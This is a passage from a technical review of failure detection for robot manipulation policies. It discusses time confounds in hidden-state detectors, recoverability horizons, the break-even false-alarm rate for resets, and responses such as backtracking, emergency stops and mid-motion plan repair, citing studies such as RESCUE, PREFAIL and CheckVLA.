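Li and colleagues ran two further tests to address that question. In both, they trained simple classifiers on earlier episodes and froze them before collecting new episodes. One classifier used 69 numbers describing the task, the elapsed time, the robot's joint and gripper readings, and its past actions. The other used those numbers plus one measure of visual novelty, the average distance from the current image's embedding to those of the five nearest images from earlier successes.

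Li and colleagues had required at least five successes and five failures per task at the quarter mark. In their first test, with 416 episodes, one task had only four successes left, so they reported the test as inconclusive. They then ran a second test with 1,248 episodes of two tasks, moving a carrot and moving a spoon.

At a quarter of the 60-step limit, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.7717 without the image and 0.7752 with it. The gain of 0.0035 was statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062) but far below 0.02, the minimum worthwhile gain set in advance. With the image, the classifier correctly ordered three or four more of every 1,000 pairs of a failure and a success. The image slightly reduced accuracy on the carrot task and improved it on the spoon task.

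The 0.77 is arguably the more interesting score. The robot's body readings and actions reached it after only 15 steps, when all the episodes had lasted equally long and elapsed time alone would have scored 0.5. The starting positions may explain part of the difference, because each task had only 24 of them and some were probably harder than others.

Vision may still be useful despite the small gain from adding the image, because the policy chooses its actions by looking at the camera image, so the actions already carry visual information. The test also added only one number, from an image network trained on ordinary photographs, and none of GR00T's own activations. A detector that reads hidden states might add more or less. No one marked when each failure began, so the test measures how well the classifiers predict the final outcome but not their lead time.

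### Policies that keep time

Reading hidden states does not automatically avoid the confound, because a policy with memory can keep track of time. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a robot model that had to put a cube on a target three times and then press a button. They inserted two five-second pauses during which nothing in the scene changed. The robot then pressed the button after only two repetitions, at almost the same step as without the pauses. When they kept the pauses out of its memory, it completed all three repetitions.

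A failure detector trained on hidden states like these could learn to measure elapsed time even without a step counter. Comparing rollouts at the same step would remove the benefit of timing from the detector's measured performance, but would not show what it had learned. Pausing the robot could also help show this. If the robot stands still in an unchanged scene and the failure score keeps climbing, the detector is probably responding to time.

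## RESCUE: whether an alarm is worth acting on

A detector can predict failure without relying on elapsed time and still make a robot less productive. Its alarms may come when nothing can save the attempt, or they may interrupt so many good attempts that the interruptions reduce productivity more than the failures do. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured both problems by returning to saved moments in simulated rollouts and trying different responses.

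### Replaying a failure

They ran 1,562 episodes of tabletop tasks with two robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that plans eight steps at a time). Each time the robot replanned, they saved the full state of the simulator and the policy as a checkpoint. They then ran the rest of the episode from these checkpoints, 128,340 times in total.

In some replays the policy continued without interruption, and in others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze for eight steps, lowered the arm and opened the gripper if the gripper was closed, pulled back, and returned control to the policy. The experimenters added small random errors to the policy's arm movements, because OpenVLA-OFT always chooses the same actions in the same state and would otherwise repeat its failure exactly.

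The replays give an estimate of Q(sₜ, a), the probability that response a leads to success from checkpoint sₜ in the time remaining. The recoverability horizon is the last checkpoint at which the best available response succeeds often enough:

H = max{t : maxₐ Q(sₜ, a) ≥ τ}

The main analysis sets τ at 0.5. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so at least ten of 16 replays must succeed. Adding a response or allowing more time can move the horizon even when the robot's state is the same.

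On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 attempts. Only 14 of these failures had a checkpoint from which the policy could recover by continuing. The other 52 had none, even at the start. The median horizon, or last good chance to recover, was step 44 of 220. In failures where these events occurred, the horizon typically came about seven steps after the first attempt to grasp and 34 steps before the robot dropped the object, so it often passed before anything had visibly gone wrong.

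When the recovery script was also available, 34 failures had a recoverable checkpoint, with a median horizon at step 64. The script did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response alone. When the experimenters weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one noise level and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher one.

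Rescue can also become possible again after an earlier chance has passed. In 8 of 20 failures that the experimenters replayed more often, the script's success rate did not simply decline over time. The horizon is therefore the last good moment to act, but some earlier moments may be bad times to act.

### Late alarms and random alarms

The experimenters tested four kinds of monitor. One counted the replanning steps since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre, another measured how jerky the commands were, and a third measured how much eight sampled actions differed. The fourth was a SAFE-style detector trained on OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states. When the policy continued, every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures with both an alarm and a horizon.

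The horizon usually comes so early that most alarms would miss it, so late alarms are not necessarily a sign of poor timing. If the horizon is at step 44, an alarm at a random step of a 220-step attempt comes too late 80% of the time. With the actual horizons in the OpenVLA-OFT tests, random alarms were late in about 73% of recoverable failures. A monitor's lateness should therefore be compared with that of random alarms on the same episodes. On LIBERO-Plus, the SAFE-style monitor's timing was within the range expected of random alarms, but the test had at most 14 failures to score and could have missed a modest advantage.

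Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured the trade-off between raising alarms early and avoiding false ones. They ran OpenVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks and trained a simple classifier on sparse features of its first-layer activations. They defined the point of no return in each failure as the first tested state from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. To find it, they restored simulator states around the alarm and around sharp rises in the failure score, and ran four continuations from each state.

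| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead time of those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A system that stopped a random 64% of attempts at the first step would catch about 64% of failures in time, so the classifier's advantage over random alarms at the lowest threshold is 24 percentage points. At the other two thresholds, the advantage is 30 and 19 points.

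The deadlines are rough estimates. Four continuations give an imprecise success rate, and replays that start late can fail simply because they run out of time. When fewer than 100 steps remained, only 0.2% succeeded.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Suppose the system responds to every alarm by stopping the robot, resetting the scene and starting a new attempt. *RESCUE* expresses all costs in resets. Each step costs c, which is about 0.00103 for OpenVLA-OFT, so a typical successful attempt of 97 steps costs about a tenth of a reset. C is the average cost of completing a task if the system never intervenes, including the resets and new attempts after failures.

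A correct alarm saves only the steps the robot would have wasted, because a failed attempt needs a reset with or without the alarm. If a failed attempt lasts T_f steps and the alarm comes at step t_d, the alarm saves c(T_f − t_d).

A false alarm costs one reset plus the cost of completing a task from the beginning, minus the steps that the interrupted attempt still had to run. If that attempt would have taken T_s steps and the alarm came at step t_fa, the cost is

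L = 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)

Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that set off an alarm, and f the false-alarm rate. The average saving per attempt is p·d·c(T_f − t_d), and the average loss is (1 − p)·f·L. Setting them equal gives the break-even rate:

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d·c(T_f − t_d)/L

For the monitor that counts steps without movement, the inputs on LIBERO-Plus were p = 0.137, d = 0.879, T_f = 220, t_d = 133, T_s = 116, t_fa = 62 and C = 0.297. A correct alarm saved 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets, and a false alarm cost 1.241 resets. It therefore took about 14 correct alarms to pay for one false one. The break-even rate was

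f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241 = 1.01%

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Over 100 attempts, the monitor's 12 correct alarms would save about 1.1 resets, while its six false alarms would add about 7.8. Acting on its alarms required 0.084 more resets per completed task than never intervening. With π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even a detector that detected every failure at the first step would save only 220 steps per failure, or 0.23 resets for OpenVLA-OFT. Its alarms would be worth acting on only if the false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8 to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came. A common target of 5% is therefore too high for this response.

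OpenVLA failed in 48% of attempts in the study by Rogers and colleagues, a high rate that would allow more false alarms. Its failures ran to 520 steps. If a successful attempt takes about 250 steps and costs a tenth as much as a reset, an ideal detector could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% and still be worth using. Their classifier's rate was 14% even at its strictest threshold.

The formula assumes that each new attempt comes from the same mix of tasks, so a robot that fails at one task can move on to another. This assumption is generous because most of OpenVLA-OFT's failures were unrecoverable from the start, and a second attempt at the same task might well fail too.

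### Acting on SAFE-style alarms

The SAFE-style monitor ranked failures well, but its threshold, set for 5% false alarms on validation data, produced an average of 26.5% on held-out data. Stopping and resetting on its alarms required 0.50 more resets per completed task than never intervening. By the formula, false alarms at that rate would account for roughly 0.45 of those extra resets, so the threshold contributed more to the increase than any failure to recognise trouble. In SAFE's own tests, thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks.

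The same monitor did better when failures were common. In three of six cases with the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, acting on its alarms led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, for a policy that failed in 34% of attempts.

These savings are small and uncertain. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ran a stricter analysis that treated variants of the same task as related. None of the 15 combinations of monitor and test setting had a clearly lower cost than never intervening, although the monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on common measures of detection and timing.

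Five of the 15 did beat random alarms raised at the same rate. But a deliberately reversed version of the movement monitor also beat random alarms in all four settings, so beating them is weak evidence that a monitor is useful. The hard baseline to beat here is leaving the robot alone, rather than asking for help at random as in CoinRun.

The experimenters also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data. None of the other three clearly reduced cost.

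### What would change the verdict

The break-even rate depends on circumstances unrelated to the detector. The table shows how the rate for the movement monitor on OpenVLA-OFT changes as each circumstance changes on its own, with the monitor's alarms held fixed.

| Circumstance | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| As measured | 1.0% |
| The policy fails in 5% of attempts | 0.4% |
| The policy fails in 34% of attempts | 2.4% |
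| A successful attempt costs half a reset instead of a tenth | 4.0% |
| Each failure also does damage worth one reset, and every correct alarm prevents it | 10.9% |
| The same damage, but only half of the correct alarms come in time | 5.9% |

A higher failure rate helps less than a smaller reset penalty, because it also makes the new attempt after a false alarm more likely to fail. The original penalty for a reset equals that for 970 steps, or about 49 seconds at 20 steps a second. For acting on alarms to be worthwhile at the monitor's 7.25% false-alarm rate, the penalty would have to be less than that for about 76 steps, or four seconds.

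Potential damage has the largest effect on whether an alarm is worth acting on, but *RESCUE* has no data on it. Its failures were all timeouts, so the worst outcome was some wasted steps and a reset. If the robot can break a glass or hurt someone, the benefit of a correct alarm may far outweigh the disruption from a false one, so a detector with many false alarms can still be worthwhile. But the alarm has to come before the harm to prevent it, whereas a late alarm in a run that would time out still saves the remaining time.

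### A cheaper response than a reset

When the experimenters sent the same alarms to the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. A false alarm then interrupts the robot only briefly, and the robot may still finish the attempt. Even with the recovery script, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening on the two main conditions.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, had more success with a similar response. When a SAFE-style detector predicts failure, the robot retraces its recent arm movements and the policy tries again. On the long LIBERO tasks, this raised the success rate from 61.0% to 68.4% for the small robot model SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The gain for π0.5 is the least certain, because it was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6 on random seeds that weren't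 used to choose the settings.

Several differences may explain why this worked better. The detector was trained on far more data, about 8,000 to 20,000 rollouts per policy, and tested on the same groups of tasks. At its chosen threshold for π0.5, it flagged 80% of held-out failures and only 2% of successes. Landeg and Tambe also counted successes within a step limit twice the usual length, so a retreat that delayed a good attempt did not lower the success rate if the robot still finished in time.

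They give a simple rule for when such a response helps. If a share F of attempts fail and a share S succeed, and the response rescues a share r of the failures but spoils a share b of the successes, the success rate changes by

rF − bS

On one group of easier tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lose more than rescuing every failure would gain. The alarm threshold also has to suit what the robot does after an alarm. With a lower threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5's success rate on the long tasks fell by 1.9 percentage points. The extra retreats may have used up too much of the time limit.

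*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar limit for language-model agents, where even perfect failure prediction would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points because interrupting an agent has its own drawbacks.

### The last moment to stop a falling object

Some failures have a sharper deadline for intervention than a timeout. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. The attempt fails if the object falls off. Once it slides fast enough, even an emergency stop cannot keep it on the tray.

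They found the deadline by replaying each failure with an emergency stop at different times. If the object fell at step 64, they would first stop the robot at step 32. If that saved the object, they would try step 48 next, and otherwise step 16. Halving the interval this way finds the last successful stop in about six replays. They did this in simulation and on a physical arm, where someone had to reset the scene each time.

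The search assumes that if stopping at one moment works, stopping earlier would work too. This may not always be true, because an abrupt stop at high speed could throw the object off. The recovery script's success rate was uneven in *RESCUE*, so the assumption needs to be checked for each response.

The monitor uses camera images, the object's motion relative to the tray, and readings from the robot's joints, but not the policy's internal activity. Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after the deadline as a false positive, which is much stricter than usual. On the physical robot, the smallest version had 94% precision and 98.5% recall. The recall is somewhat inflated because late alarms do not count as misses. The FAIL-Detect scores raised an alarm in every attempt.

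On average, correct alarms came 93% of the way to the deadline. The researchers regard this as a strength, since stopping earlier than necessary wastes time, but such late alarms leave little room for delay. If the deadline is 0.8 seconds into the movement, the margin is about 56 milliseconds.

Slowing down can be better than stopping. In one demonstration, a robot would have dropped an object 0.86 seconds into a planned 1.2-second movement. When it slowed down as the predicted risk rose, it finished in 1.3 seconds without dropping the object. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

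### Repairing a plan while the robot moves

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets a deadline for a different response, which is to rewrite the rest of the robot's current plan. The simulated household robot plans 50 steps, or five seconds, at a time. A separate world model predicts what the cameras should show as the robot carries out the plan. If the images differ too much from the predictions, the policy computes a new ending for the plan while the robot keeps moving.

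The deadline, called the irreversibility time, is the earliest moment after which none of the tested repairs restores success. An alarm is timely if it comes after the disturbance begins and the new plan is ready before the deadline. The deadline resembles the recoverability horizon but does not require the repair to succeed in at least half of the replays.

The researchers disturbed the robot by pushing its base, shifting its joints, or pushing or moving objects. They compared the world-model detector with a classifier that reads the policy's internal features. With both set to a false-alarm rate of about 5% per episode, the world-model detector raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the failures and the internal classifier in 68.6%. After allowing for the time needed to compute a new plan, the timely alarms left 13.2 steps (1.3 seconds) to spare with the world-model detector and 10.0 steps (1.0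 second) with the internal classifier.

Much of the difference arose because the policy computes new features only when it makes a new plan, so the classifier could not react to an object that slipped afterwards. Recomputing the features at every step raised the classifier's timely detection to 73.1%. But this took about 382 extra policy calls per episode and 344 milliseconds per score, which is too slow for a robot that acts every 100 milliseconds.

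The world-model detector was also useful when the policy seemed confident. Among undisturbed attempts, those with low policy uncertainty but high world-model risk made up 25% of the total and 48% of the failures. FIPER's rule would miss these failures.

A timely alarm often did not save the attempt. After the disturbances, a single repair rescued 16.9% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. In undisturbed attempts, where the system could intervene repeatedly, it rescued 21.6% and spoiled 2.7%, and the overall success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. If the 21.6% and 2.7% rates stayed the same for a better policy, Landeg and Tambe's rule implies that the system would do more harm than good once the policy failed in fewer than about 11% of attempts.

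Repair speed mattered as much as detection. The robot succeeded in 55.8% of the disturbed attempts with an instant repair, 47.6% with the normal delay of three steps, and 31.4% with a delay of ten steps, or one second. The ten-step delay was worse than ignoring the alarm until the next regular plan, which gave 34.0%.
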